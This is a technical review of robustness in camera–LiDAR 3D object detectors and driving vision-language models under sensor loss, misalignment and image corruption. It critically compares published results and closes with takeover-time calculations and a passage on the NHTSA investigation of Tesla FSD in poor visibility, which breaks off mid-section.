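A camera picture and a cloud of laser points have different shapes, so a network can't simply add them together. BEVFusion, a widely used detector, redraws both as a map of the road seen from above. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, build on this design, which works as follows:

1. One encoder computes features from the camera pictures, and another computes features from the LiDAR points.
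2. The network estimates how far away each part of a picture is and uses that distance to place the camera features on an overhead grid.
3. It flattens the LiDAR features onto the same grid. LiDAR measures distance directly, so this step needs no estimate.
4. It joins the camera and LiDAR vectors in each grid cell end to end.
5. A further network processes the combined grid, corrects small misalignments and outputs the boxes.

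The network in the last step learns from examples in which both maps are present. Suppose one of its units computes 0.8L + 0.3C, where L and C are the LiDAR and camera evidence for a car in one cell, and the detector reports a car when the total exceeds 0.6. If L and C are both 0.9, the total is 0.99. Without the cameras, the total is 0.72, and the detector still reports the car. Without the LiDAR, it is 0.27, and the detector misses the car even though the camera evidence is still 0.9.

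Ordinary training does not discourage those weights. LiDAR gives more exact positions, so relying on it lowers the training loss as long as the sensor never fails.

### How to score a 3D detector

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class, seen from above. Accepting less confident detections raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of detections that are correct. Average precision (AP) summarises precision across the levels of recall. With ten classes c and four distance limits d (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres),

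mAP = (1/40) Σ AP(c, d).

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also takes into account how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds:

NDS = ½ mAP + (1/10) Σ [1 − min(1, eᵢ)],

where e₁ to e₅ are the average errors in position, size, direction, speed and attributes, such as whether a vehicle is parked. A detector called CMT, for example, has an mAP of 72.0% on the test set and errors of 0.279, 0.235, 0.308, 0.259 and 0.112. Its NDS is therefore 0.360 + 0.381, or 74.1%.

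NDS can fall more slowly than mAP because its error terms cover only the objects that the detector found. A detector that misses half the cars but locates the rest well still gets most of the points that NDS gives for accuracy.

### Losing LiDAR is much worse than losing the cameras

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on nuScenes-R, a version of the nuScenes validation set with simulated sensor failures. One test removed every LiDAR point, and another set all six camera images to zero. Each cell gives mAP, then NDS, in per cent.

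| Detector | Trained with sensors missing | All sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | No | 68.5 / 71.4 | 0.2 / 4.0 | 58.8 / 66.1 |
| DeepInteraction | No | 69.9 / 72.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 55.1 |
| UniTR | No | 70.5 / 73.3 | 0.1 / 1.5 | 60.4 / 67.4 |
| MetaBEV | Yes | 68.0 / 71.5 | 39.0 / 42.6 | 63.6 / 69.2 |
| CMT | Yes | 70.3 / 72.9 | 38.3 / 44.7 | 61.7 / 68.1 |
| MoME | Yes | 71.2 / 73.6 | 42.5 / 48.2 | 63.6 / 69.5 |

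The camera images still held plenty of information. DETR3D, an older camera-only detector, has an mAP of 34.9% on the same scenes, far higher than BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and UniTR scored without LiDAR.

Losing only some of the cameras does less damage. MoME's mAP fell from 71.2% to 68.6% with one camera missing and to 66.6% with three missing. But these scores are averages over every direction around the car, so the loss could be much larger in a missing camera's view.

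### Removing sensors during training

The simplest remedy is to remove a sensor at random while the network trains. Park and colleagues follow CMT in removing the cameras a third of the time, the LiDAR a third of the time, and nothing in the remaining third. When the whole detector trains this way, the average loss it minimises is

L = ⅓ L(both) + ⅓ L(cameras only) + ⅓ L(LiDAR only).

The unit in the example above would now miss cars whenever only the camera is available, so training would push it or other units to give more weight to the camera.

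However, copies of the same detector can differ in this ability. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, tested CMT's officially released weights on cameras alone and measured an mAP of 0.26%, compared with 38.3% in Park and colleagues' test. Both groups report 35.0% for another detector, UniBEV, so a general difference in testing probably doesn't explain the gap. The released copy of CMT may have been trained with all its sensors present.

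The detector in *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, February 2026) was also trained with sensors missing, using a dropout probability of 0.15. The paper reports that the detector kept 87.9% of its NDS without cameras and 79.7% without LiDAR. The table compares these shares with those implied by Park and colleagues' scores.

| Detector | NDS kept without cameras (%) | NDS kept without LiDAR (%) |
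|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, not trained for missing sensors | 92.6 | 5.6 |
| CMT | 93.4 | 61.3 |
| MoME | 94.4 | 65.5 |
| MambaFusion | 87.9 | 79.7 |

The 87.9% is not evidence that the training helped, because BEVFusion kept a larger share of its score without that training. But MambaFusion started from a higher score, 77.9%, so it would still be slightly ahead of BEVFusion after losing its cameras.

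MambaFusion's result without LiDAR is much more impressive, implying an NDS of about 62% and an mAP of about 50%, well above MoME's 48.2% and 42.5%. MambaFusion processes clips of eight frames, which could help it judge distance from cameras alone. The benefit would be less surprising if it still had LiDAR data from earlier frames.

But some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. MambaFusion's published mAP and errors on the test set give an NDS of about 76.3%, not the reported 77.2%. Its average position error on the validation set is 0.618 metres in one table and 0.222 metres in another. Narayanan and colleagues also describe mAP on nuScenes as a measure of box overlap, but the official version uses distances between centres. These may only be reporting mistakes, but the 79.7% needs an independent test.

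### A separate decoder for each situation

MoME, a detector built by Park and colleagues, keeps a damaged sensor from interfering with a working one. It starts with a fixed set of object queries, which are learned vectors that each have a reference point in 3D space and represent one possible object. A decoder updates each query using sensor features, and a small network then converts the query into a box and a class. MoME has a camera decoder, a LiDAR decoder and a joint decoder, and sends each query to only one of them.

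A router projects the query's reference point onto the LiDAR map and into a camera image. It uses the LiDAR features in a 5×5 window and the camera features in a 15×15 window around those points to compute a probability for each decoder, then sends the query to the decoder with the highest probability.

Park and colleagues first trained the decoders with every sensor working. They then froze the decoders and trained the router with sensors missing at random. Since they had removed the sensors themselves, they knew which decoder the router should choose: the camera decoder when LiDAR was missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were missing, and the joint decoder otherwise.

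The router sent most queries to the decoder that matched the working sensors. With all sensors working, 94% of queries went to the joint decoder and 6% to the camera decoder. When LiDAR was missing, 92% went to the camera decoder, and when the cameras were missing, all queries went to the LiDAR decoder. MoME's mAP was 4.2 points higher than CMT's without LiDAR and 1.9 points higher without cameras, and the routing added only 4 milliseconds per frame.

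MoME's lead over CMT was larger when the LiDAR covered only a narrow sector, at 6.7 points for 120 degrees and 9.0 points for 60 degrees. Choosing separately for each object matters here because some objects still have LiDAR points and others have none. In the 120-degree test, MoME scored 50.6% when its router used local windows and 25.7% when the router could attend to the whole scene.

Park and colleagues tried a simpler design that runs all three decoders and keeps the most confident answer, but mAP fell to 33.4% even with every sensor working. The decoders had learned separately, so 80% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 80% from another.

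Routing appears to contribute less in bad weather. In simulated fog, the router still sent 99% of queries to the joint decoder, so switching decoders can't explain much of why MoME's mAP was slightly higher than CMT's (67.9% vs. 66.3%).

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) is designed to give the router more information about such conditions by combining the local evidence around each query with a summary of the whole scene. During training, the detector learns to make this summary match a written description of conditions such as the weather and time of day. At run time, it computes the summary from the sensors alone.

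With clean data, the scene summary raised mAP only from 70.8% to 71.1%. In simulated fog, Zhao and colleagues report 69.2% for SARFusion and 61.4% for CMT, a lead of 7.8 points. Park and colleagues' higher figure for CMT would reduce that lead to 2.9 points, and MoME would be only 1.3 points behind SARFusion. When a sensor is missing completely, Zhao and colleagues show that most queries go to the working sensor's decoder, but they do not show how many objects the detector then finds.

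### One fusion module for either input

Essl and colleagues kept BEVFusion's overhead map and changed the way it combines the sensors. Joining two vectors end to end produces a longer vector, so the next network always expects both parts. SB-BEVFusion instead gives the camera and LiDAR maps the same number of values per cell and averages them:

F = ½ F_camera + ½ F_LiDAR.

The average has the same shape as either map alone, so if one sensor is missing, the other map can go straight to the next network. Essl and colleagues trained that network on each scene with both sensors, with LiDAR alone and with cameras alone, while keeping the earlier encoders fixed. The table gives mAP and then NDS, in per cent, on the nuScenes validation set.

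| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 / 70.3 | 56.4 / 53.6 | 1.1 / 10.7 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 / 69.7 | 64.5 / 69.6 | 20.0 / 24.4 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 / 68.5 | 58.2 / 65.3 | 35.0 / 42.4 |

SB-BEVFusion lost only 0.1 points of NDS without its cameras. It therefore handles camera failure very well, but this also means the cameras added very little to its score when they worked.

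On cameras alone, it did much better than BEVFusion but worse than UniBEV. Essl and colleagues suggest that UniBEV has a better method of building its camera map. They also kept the encoders fixed, which may have contributed because the camera encoder could not adapt to working without LiDAR.

The module also needs a signal that a sensor is missing. A disconnected camera can easily trigger one, but a faulty camera that still sends pictures may not.

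### Sensors that come and go

A loose connection may cut out for a moment and then recover. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving each sensor a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of dropping out at each time step. The cameras and LiDAR failed independently, so both were missing 9% of the time at the 30% setting and 25% of the time at the 50% setting. When both are missing, routing and single-sensor modules have no data to use.

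ModalPatch predicts a missing sensor's features from earlier frames. It stores each sensor's features from the last six frames, predicts how they have changed, and adds that change to the most recent set. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is and gives less reliable parts less weight when combining the sensors. Li and colleagues trained this module separately and attached it to existing detectors without retraining them. The table gives mAP, in per cent, before and after ModalPatch was added.

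| Detector | 10% dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
| CMT | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |

The module reduced the average speed of the study's four detectors only from 5.33 to 4.90 frames per second. But its predictions can't include a pedestrian who steps into the road after both sensors drop out. During a long outage, it also has to base new predictions on its earlier ones, so errors can build up.

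Long outages are rare when a sensor drops out independently at each step. If the chance of dropout is 30% per step, a sensor has a 0.24% chance of being missing for any given run of five steps. A broken cable or a restarting computer can easily cause a longer gap, so these results apply more to brief interruptions than to lasting faults.

### A sensor that is wrong but not missing

Fusion also fails when both sensors work but the software uses the wrong orientation for them. If a camera has turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away is placed about 87 centimetres to one side. MambaFusion's map has cells half a metre wide, so the camera and LiDAR evidence for that object could fall in different cells.

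Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that calibration can drift by 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles on the road. They tested an error of one degree and 10 centimetres in the cameras' assumed positions. Without a module to correct the alignment, a version of MambaFusion fell from 73.2% to 67.9% NDS. With the module, which estimates the offset between the two maps, it fell from 74.8% to 71.6%.

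Severe misalignment can be worse than having no cameras. Essl and colleagues measured an NDS of 44.1% for SB-BEVFusion under their strongest spatial misalignment, compared with 69.6% on LiDAR alone. Switching the cameras off would have recovered about 25 points if the camera map was misplaced, but it wouldn't have helped if the LiDAR points were. Mistimed data at the strongest setting also did more harm than missing cameras, lowering NDS to 47.1%.

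A detector could give less weight to a sensor that seems unreliable. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on matching and corrupted pairs of camera and LiDAR features to recognise whether the two belong together. The network uses those features to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each sensor, and multiplies the sensor's contribution by that score.

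This works only if the fault can be recognised from the sensor data. When a camera shows an empty lane and the LiDAR shows an object in it, the disagreement indicates that something is wrong but not which sensor is correct.

### Driving VLMs with extra sensors

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends corruption tests to VLMs that output a path for the car. Its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, has 250 driving scenarios from the nuScenes validation set under each of eleven corruptions. Six affect the sensors: darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. All six corrupt the camera images, and all except darkness, which doesn't affect LiDAR, also corrupt the LiDAR data. The other five alter the text prompt, for example by deleting words or adding a passenger's conversation.

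Their own model, RoboDriveVLM, converts LiDAR and radar data into overhead images and processes them with the camera images. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths over three seconds, followed by the collision rate in per cent.

| System | Clean | Dark | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, not a VLM | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 1.18 / 1.18 |
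| DriveVLM | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.38 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.22 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.25 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.16 |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.14 |

LiDAR and radar helped in fog, where the full model's path error was a third lower than the camera-only version's. But neither version lost a sensor it normally uses, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if LiDAR or radar failed.

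Liao and colleagues conclude that VLMs are more robust than systems without a language model. They base this partly on UniAD, which has no language model and whose collision rate rose ninefold with motion blur. That evidence is shaky because UniAD's path error and collision rate for motion blur are both exactly 1.18, which could be a copying error. All the VLMs also share one base model, LLaVA-Interleave, and Liao and colleagues wrote their own versions of DriveVLM and a similar system called OpenEMMA, so the results may not apply to the originals.

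VLMs can also fail by producing text that isn't a usable path. Ordinary path and collision measures leave these cases out, so Liao and colleagues add a penalty:

score = (corrupted error / clean error) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs).

A path score of 100% means no deterioration. When an attacker altered the prompt, about half of RoboDriveVLM's outputs (2,916) were invalid, and its path score was 151%. It would have received the same score if every path had been valid but had 51% more error. The penalty for invalid outputs therefore seems too small for a car, which needs a path in every frame.

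The adapted version updates itself on 32 test samples without being given the correct answers. It generates one path from the cameras, another from the LiDAR and a third from all the sensors, then trains on the path to which it assigns the highest probability. This reduced invalid outputs under attack from 2,916 to 32. When words were missing from the prompt, it reduced the path error from 1.35 to 0.67 metres.

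The gains under sensor corruption were smaller and less consistent. Adaptation reduced both path error and collisions in darkness. In fog, it lowered the collision rate from 0.17% to 0.14% but raised the path error from 0.41 to 0.44 metres. With fewer than 6,000 frames per corruption, that drop of 0.03 percentage points in the collision rate represents only about two frames.

The method also assumes that the most probable path is the most reliable one. The tests in fog and darkness showed that confidence can stay high when an image becomes unreadable, so a model could train itself on wrong predictions made with high confidence. A car would also need to collect samples and update its model first, so the method would not help in the first seconds after a sensor fails.

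## What makes a model more reliable on bad images?

Researchers have tried repairing damaged images, describing the scene in text, training on damaged images, having the model diagnose the damage first, and rewarding it for declining to answer. Most of these methods raise average scores by a few points, but few tests include types of damage that weren't in the training data.

### Repairing the picture first

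Xie and colleagues built a repair system around the ability of VLMs to name a corruption when asked. Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU) works in three steps:

1. A VLM receives the camera pictures and names the corruption.
2. The system runs a restoration model trained for that corruption.
3. The repaired pictures go to a 3D object detector that uses only cameras.

InternVL2 selected the repairs. To make them, Xie and colleagues trained six copies of AirNet, an image-restoration network, one for each corruption. They used 600 nuScenes images, which they corrupted with software. They then tested two detectors, BEVFormer and DETR3D, on other scenes with the same six corruptions. The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS) before and after repair, in per cent.

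| Corruption | Named correctly (%) | BEVFormer | DETR3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 66.3 | 16.9 → 41.3 | 17.2 → 39.4 |
| Motion blur | 17.4 | 22.9 → 28.4 | 22.2 → 26.7 |
| Darkness | 75.2 | 25.3 → 29.2 | 28.9 → 29.7 |
| Brightness | 51.7 | 41.7 → 42.8 | 41.8 → 41.1 |
| Fog | 100.0 | 40.6 → 41.3 | 40.5 → 39.0 |
| Colour quantisation | 99.7 | 36.4 → 29.7 | 34.0 → 28.8 |

BEVFormer's average rose from 30.64 to 35.44, a gain of 15.7%, and DETR3D's rose from 30.76 to 34.12, or 10.9%. The paper's text swaps these two percentages. Even after repair, BEVFormer reached only 69% of the 51.7 it scored on clean images.

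Snow accounts for most of the improvement. With snow excluded, BEVFormer gains an average of about 0.9 points and DETR3D loses about 0.4. RAU therefore works well on simulated snow, but its results on the other five corruptions are mixed.

A repair can do harm even when the VLM chooses the right one, as happened with colour quantisation. Quantisation replaces many similar shades with one, so the restoration model has to guess each pixel's original shade. InternVL2 recognised this corruption almost every time, but the repair lowered BEVFormer's score by 6.7 points. Leaving those images unrepaired would have raised BEVFormer's overall average to about 36.6. A system like this needs the option of leaving an image unrepaired, and its designers need to judge each repair by its effect on the detector as well as by how the image looks.

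The effect of choosing the wrong repair is harder to determine, because Xie and colleagues didn't test deliberately wrong repairs. InternVL2 recognised motion blur only 17.4% of the time, yet DETR3D's NDS rose by 4.5 points. If wrong choices had made no difference, the correctly identified pictures would have had to gain about 26 points and reach 48, well above the detector's score of 43.4 on clean pictures. The same calculation for snow gives a score of about 51. NDS isn't an exact average over pictures, but these results suggest that the wrong restoration model often helped too, or that the system didn't choose separately for each picture.

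They also give no result for clean pictures passed through RAU. This matters because most pictures taken on the road are clean, and a false alarm would send a clean picture to a restoration model that might damage it.

RAU lets engineers add a restoration model for a new corruption without retraining the detector, and it needs to run the VLM only when conditions change. However, choosing among six known corruptions is a simple classification task, and Xie and colleagues didn't compare InternVL2 with an ordinary image classifier. RAU also couldn't correct for mud on a lens until engineers added a restoration model for it.

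### Adding facts about the scene

Text can supply information that the picture has lost. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a system that finished fourth in a competition on driving questions. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B the car's speed and heading, along with a list of nearby objects and their positions, distances and states. One entry describes a stopped car 28.2 metres away. They also drew 3D boxes on the pictures, added a close-up of the object in question and wrote separate instructions for each type of question.

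The table shows their scores on the competition's corrupted images, in per cent.

| What the model received | Overall | Multiple-choice perception | Prediction | Naming the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and question | 52.8 | 68.4 | 62.0 | 82.7 |
| Speed and heading added | 56.9 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| Objects, boxes and close-up added | 58.2 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
| Instructions for each task added | 67.4 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

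These gains are poor evidence that the model interprets foggy images better. The list may contain much of the answer to a question about an object's movement, and the prompt told the model that it must rely on the list and that no other objects existed. A model following those instructions could ignore the foggy image and read the answer from the text.

The competition's scoring could also explain some of the improvement. Yu and colleagues found that a correct answer of "A" was marked wrong unless the text of the option followed it. Longer answers also tended to score higher. Their final prompt required the full option and long, detailed answers. The perfect score for naming the corruption first appeared when they added only speed and heading. Those can't reveal whether a picture is blurred or foggy, so the new instructions are a more likely explanation.

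Yu and colleagues didn't test the added scene data on clean pictures. In the competition's first phase, before the one with corrupted images, worked examples, earlier frames and a vote among several answers raised their overall score from 62.6% to 66.9%. They also don't report a run with the full scene data and black pictures, which would show how much of the later gain came from text alone.

The object list came from nuScenes annotations, which people made after the drives. A car would have to produce the list itself, and the list could be wrong if it came from the same damaged cameras. A list from LiDAR or another working sensor would be more useful. The prompt also banned words such as "maybe" and "likely", which would make it harder for the model to express doubt about a mistaken entry.

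Other hints made some answers worse. When Yu and colleagues told the model to use the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as lane markings appear to meet, its accuracy at naming corruptions rose from 82.7% to 95.2%, but its score on questions about planning for the whole scene fell from 52.2% to 38.6%. Instructions about the direction of edges in the picture had a similar effect and lowered the overall score from 52.8% to 47.3%.

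### Training on damaged pictures

Engineers can also fine-tune a model on corrupted images paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to recognise objects despite the damage. But it may learn to handle only the kinds of damage included in its training.

In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BLIP-2, an older VLM, to caption photographs with simulated snow. An expert used their software to choose 132 training pictures on which snow had caused errors about how objects relate to each other. They compared training on these with training on 132 random pictures and on a set of 4,000. The table gives results for 1,000 test photographs with the same snow. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

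| Training pictures with snow | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 1.042 |
| 4,000 | 1.080 |
| 132 chosen at random | 1.078 |
| 132 chosen by the expert | 1.081 |

The random pictures produced about 91% of the gain from the expert's choice, so careful selection added little. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare against a model fine-tuned on clean pictures, so some of the gain may have come from learning the style of the dataset's captions, which would have raised the scores without helping the model see through snow.

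A model can also adapt to damage while it is in use. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) addresses the finding that corruption makes CLIP's vectors for different images more alike. Its method guesses the category of each incoming picture, then updates the model so that the average vectors for different categories move apart, without needing labelled examples of the damage. The paper shows theoretically that guessed labels can be good enough to improve the vectors. However, a picture too damaged for useful guesses could still push the model in the wrong direction, as with RoboDriveVLM's adaptation method.

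### Diagnosing the damage before answering

Models often fail to mention image damage, so in *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to diagnose it first. The model identifies the type and intensity of the damage, describes how it affects the picture, works out what a clean picture would show, and then answers.

The 10,000 training questions use photographs with random combinations of 16 kinds of damage, including blur, darkness, compression and a dirty lens. GPT-4o wrote the example explanations. Tang and colleagues trained the model to imitate a quarter of the examples and used the rest for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several replies and learns from the ones with higher rewards.

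The diagnosis reward compares each type of damage the model names with an actual one. It is 1 − |s − s*| if the types match, where s is the intensity the model gives and s* is the true intensity, and −1 if they don't. If the true damage is motion blur at 0.7, answering "motion blur, 0.5" earns 0.8 and answering "noise" earns −1. A second reward encourages explanations of a suitable length, which is longer for more severe damage.

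The published reward formula can score a perfect diagnosis below an incomplete one when a picture has several kinds of damage. With three kinds, a perfect diagnosis earns 3 points for the matches but loses 6 for the pairs that don't match, giving −3, while correctly naming only one kind gives −1. Tang and colleagues report that the reward reduced diagnostic errors, so their software may calculate it differently.

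On R-Bench, which scores answers from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.4845 for the original model to 0.5017. Fine-tuning without explanations lowered it to 0.4471. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning is essential, but about three-quarters of that drop came from image captioning. Training on short answers may have made the model worse at writing captions, whether or not the image was corrupted.

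Results on three ordinary benchmarks suggest that the model improved more in general than in robustness. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and on images with the strongest damage.

| Benchmark | Original model | Robust-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.60 → 74.50 | 81.41 → 75.35 |
| MMStar | 54.73 → 48.66 | 56.86 → 49.53 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.22 → 60.65 | 67.71 → 63.26 |

Robust-R1 was more accurate than the original model in every condition. But damaging the images lowered its accuracy by about as much as the original model's on MMMB and RealWorldQA, and by more on MMStar. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' claim of a "markedly smaller performance drop".

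GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the reasoning in the training examples, so its explanations could include details that the damaged image no longer showed. A model trained on these explanations might also learn to fill in missing details confidently instead of reporting that they are missing.

### Redrawing the picture inside the model

Some models can generate images as well as read them. *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in a version of Bagel, a model with 7 billion parameters. This version can generate a cleaner copy of a damaged picture before answering. The generated vectors go straight into the language model's context, without being converted into pixels, alongside the features of the damaged picture.

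Hao and colleagues first tested the original Bagel on damaged training pictures. They taught the new version to answer directly where Bagel had been right and to redraw the picture where it had been wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, a valid format and good decisions about when to redraw. Because the generated vectors were linked directly to the answer, the model could learn which visual details helped it answer.

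On six benchmarks with severely damaged images, the average score rose from 59.57 to 64.96. It also rose from 66.86 to 70.27 on clean images, so about 3.4 of the 5.4 points may reflect a better model overall. The loss caused by damage shrank from 7.3 points to 5.3.

To isolate the effect of redrawing, Hao and colleagues also replaced the generated vectors with vectors from the damaged picture. The score under severe damage fell from 64.96 to 62.06, so the model was using the redrawn content, but it still scored more than two points above Bagel without it. A version that reasoned only in words averaged 60.02 across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.15 for Bagel, so verbal reasoning alone gave no benefit.

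Redrawing a picture before answering a question about it takes extra computing time, but the model did this for only 5.2% of mildly damaged pictures and 36.4% of severely damaged ones.

CLEAR's training and its six main tests each used 16 kinds of damage, apparently from the same list, so those results don't show how the model handles unfamiliar damage. On damaged pictures from R-Bench, the best outside check, CLEAR raised Bagel's score from 61.64 to 67.07. This is encouraging, although some kinds of damage may overlap with the training set. Repairing the same pictures with a separate restoration model raised Bagel's score to 65.05, more than half of CLEAR's gain, without retraining Bagel. A fine-tuned Bagel with the same restoration model might have come closer to CLEAR's score.

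Redrawing an image can also add false details. If blur has made a number plate unreadable, the generated picture may show a sharp but incorrect number. CLEAR's training rewards correct answers but has no specific reward for saying that the plate is unreadable.

### Rewarding the decision not to answer

Training can also reward a model for declining to answer when the evidence is missing, but a reward based only on the final answer can treat mistakes with different causes alike. For example, if glare hides a traffic light, one model might mistake a reflection for a green light, while another might note that it can't see the light but answer "green" anyway.

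*HumblePRM* (2026) describes rewards for individual reasoning steps, so that a model can get credit for noticing that a picture is ambiguous and learn to act on it. On 931 questions about ambiguous pictures, the trained model declined to answer because of insufficient visual evidence 61.55% of the time, compared with 48.66% for the original model and 48.34% for a version rewarded only for its final decision. These figures exclude refusals for other reasons.

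Both training methods improved on the original model by about the same amount on 1,200 questions that could be answered clearly from the picture. Indiscriminate refusal therefore probably doesn't explain the higher refusal rate on ambiguous pictures. Those pictures weren't corrupted, though, so the results don't establish that the model would decline to answer when fog obscures an image.

*Dr. No* (2026) explores a different method, which steers a model towards answering or declining by changing its internal features while it processes a question. This could use the information about answerability that He and Chen found inside models. It is difficult to increase refusals only when evidence is missing.

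Researchers also need to check that a model refuses for the right reason. He and Chen use one language model to judge whether a reply declines for lack of visual evidence, and another to check whether the reply identifies what is missing. A model that has only learned to write "the image is unclear" could pass the first check but should fail the second.

Strict abstention can remove many useful answers. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) measures this with 1,440 claims about whether an object is present in a picture. To keep false claims to 5% or less of those it let through, a filter could let through only 18% of all the claims. If half the claims were true, as the balanced design implies, only about a third of the true ones got through. With a limit of 20% false claims, the filter let through 40% of all the claims.

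The method proposed in *Look Again Before You Abstain* gathers more visual evidence before declining to judge a claim. One check hides the part of the picture where the object should be and measures whether the claim becomes less likely. With the extra evidence, the method ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 87.9% of the time, up from 83.8%. A second look can recover evidence the model overlooked, but if mud covers the object, the system needs another picture or another sensor.

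## What does this mean for vehicles and medicine?

A fast-moving car may not have time to take a second picture. Harm from a bad image usually happens in four steps: fog, glare or dirt degrades the sensor's image; the software doesn't detect the problem; it keeps producing plausible output, such as reporting a clear road; and the driver or backup system detects the problem too late.

### How much warning a driver needs

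At 29 metres a second (about 65 miles an hour), a driver who needs two seconds to take over travels 58 metres before braking. Braking hard, at a = 7 metres per second squared, takes another v²/2a = 29²/14, or about 60 metres. To stop before reaching a stationary car, the driver needs a warning about 118 metres away, which is 4.1 seconds before the vehicle would hit the car if it didn't slow down.

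The table uses the same calculation to show the speed at impact, in metres per second, for earlier and later warnings. The calculation assumes the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes.

| Warning before impact | Driver takes over in 2 seconds | Driver takes over in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 | 29 |
| 3 seconds | 21 | 29 |
| 4 seconds | 5 | 29 |
| 6 seconds | Stops in time | 21 |
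| 8 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The time drivers take to resume control from an automated vehicle varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 29 metres a second would travel 55 to 745 metres. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else.

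Many of these experiments let drivers look away from the road, which driver-assistance systems do not permit. An attentive driver may brake without an alert. But a driver can't tell from seeing fog whether the software can still detect the car ahead, and may not be able to see dirt on a camera at all.

A system that detects the problem can also help by slowing the vehicle. At half the speed, the vehicle travels 29 metres during the two-second takeover and about 15 while braking, so the driver needs about 44 metres to stop instead of 118.

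### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers in time when camera visibility is poor. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but Tesla classes it as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which means the driver must supervise it throughout. FSD crashes are relevant here because the system relies on cameras alone and has a separate function, the degradation detection system, to detect when they are impaired. The crashes are not evidence that VLMs cause crashes, because FSD isn't a question-answering VLM.

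NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions in four reported crashes. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA's description of the suspected problem became more specific as the investigation went on. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, now including 2025 and 2026 models. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

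By then the case included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's summaries don't give the warning times in seconds, but the table above shows that a driver can do little in one second.

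Nine crashes can't show how often the system fails, because NHTSA selected them for having gone wrong. The total leaves out every drive through fog on which FSD warned the driver in time or drove safely without a warning. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported for part of the period, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

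### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

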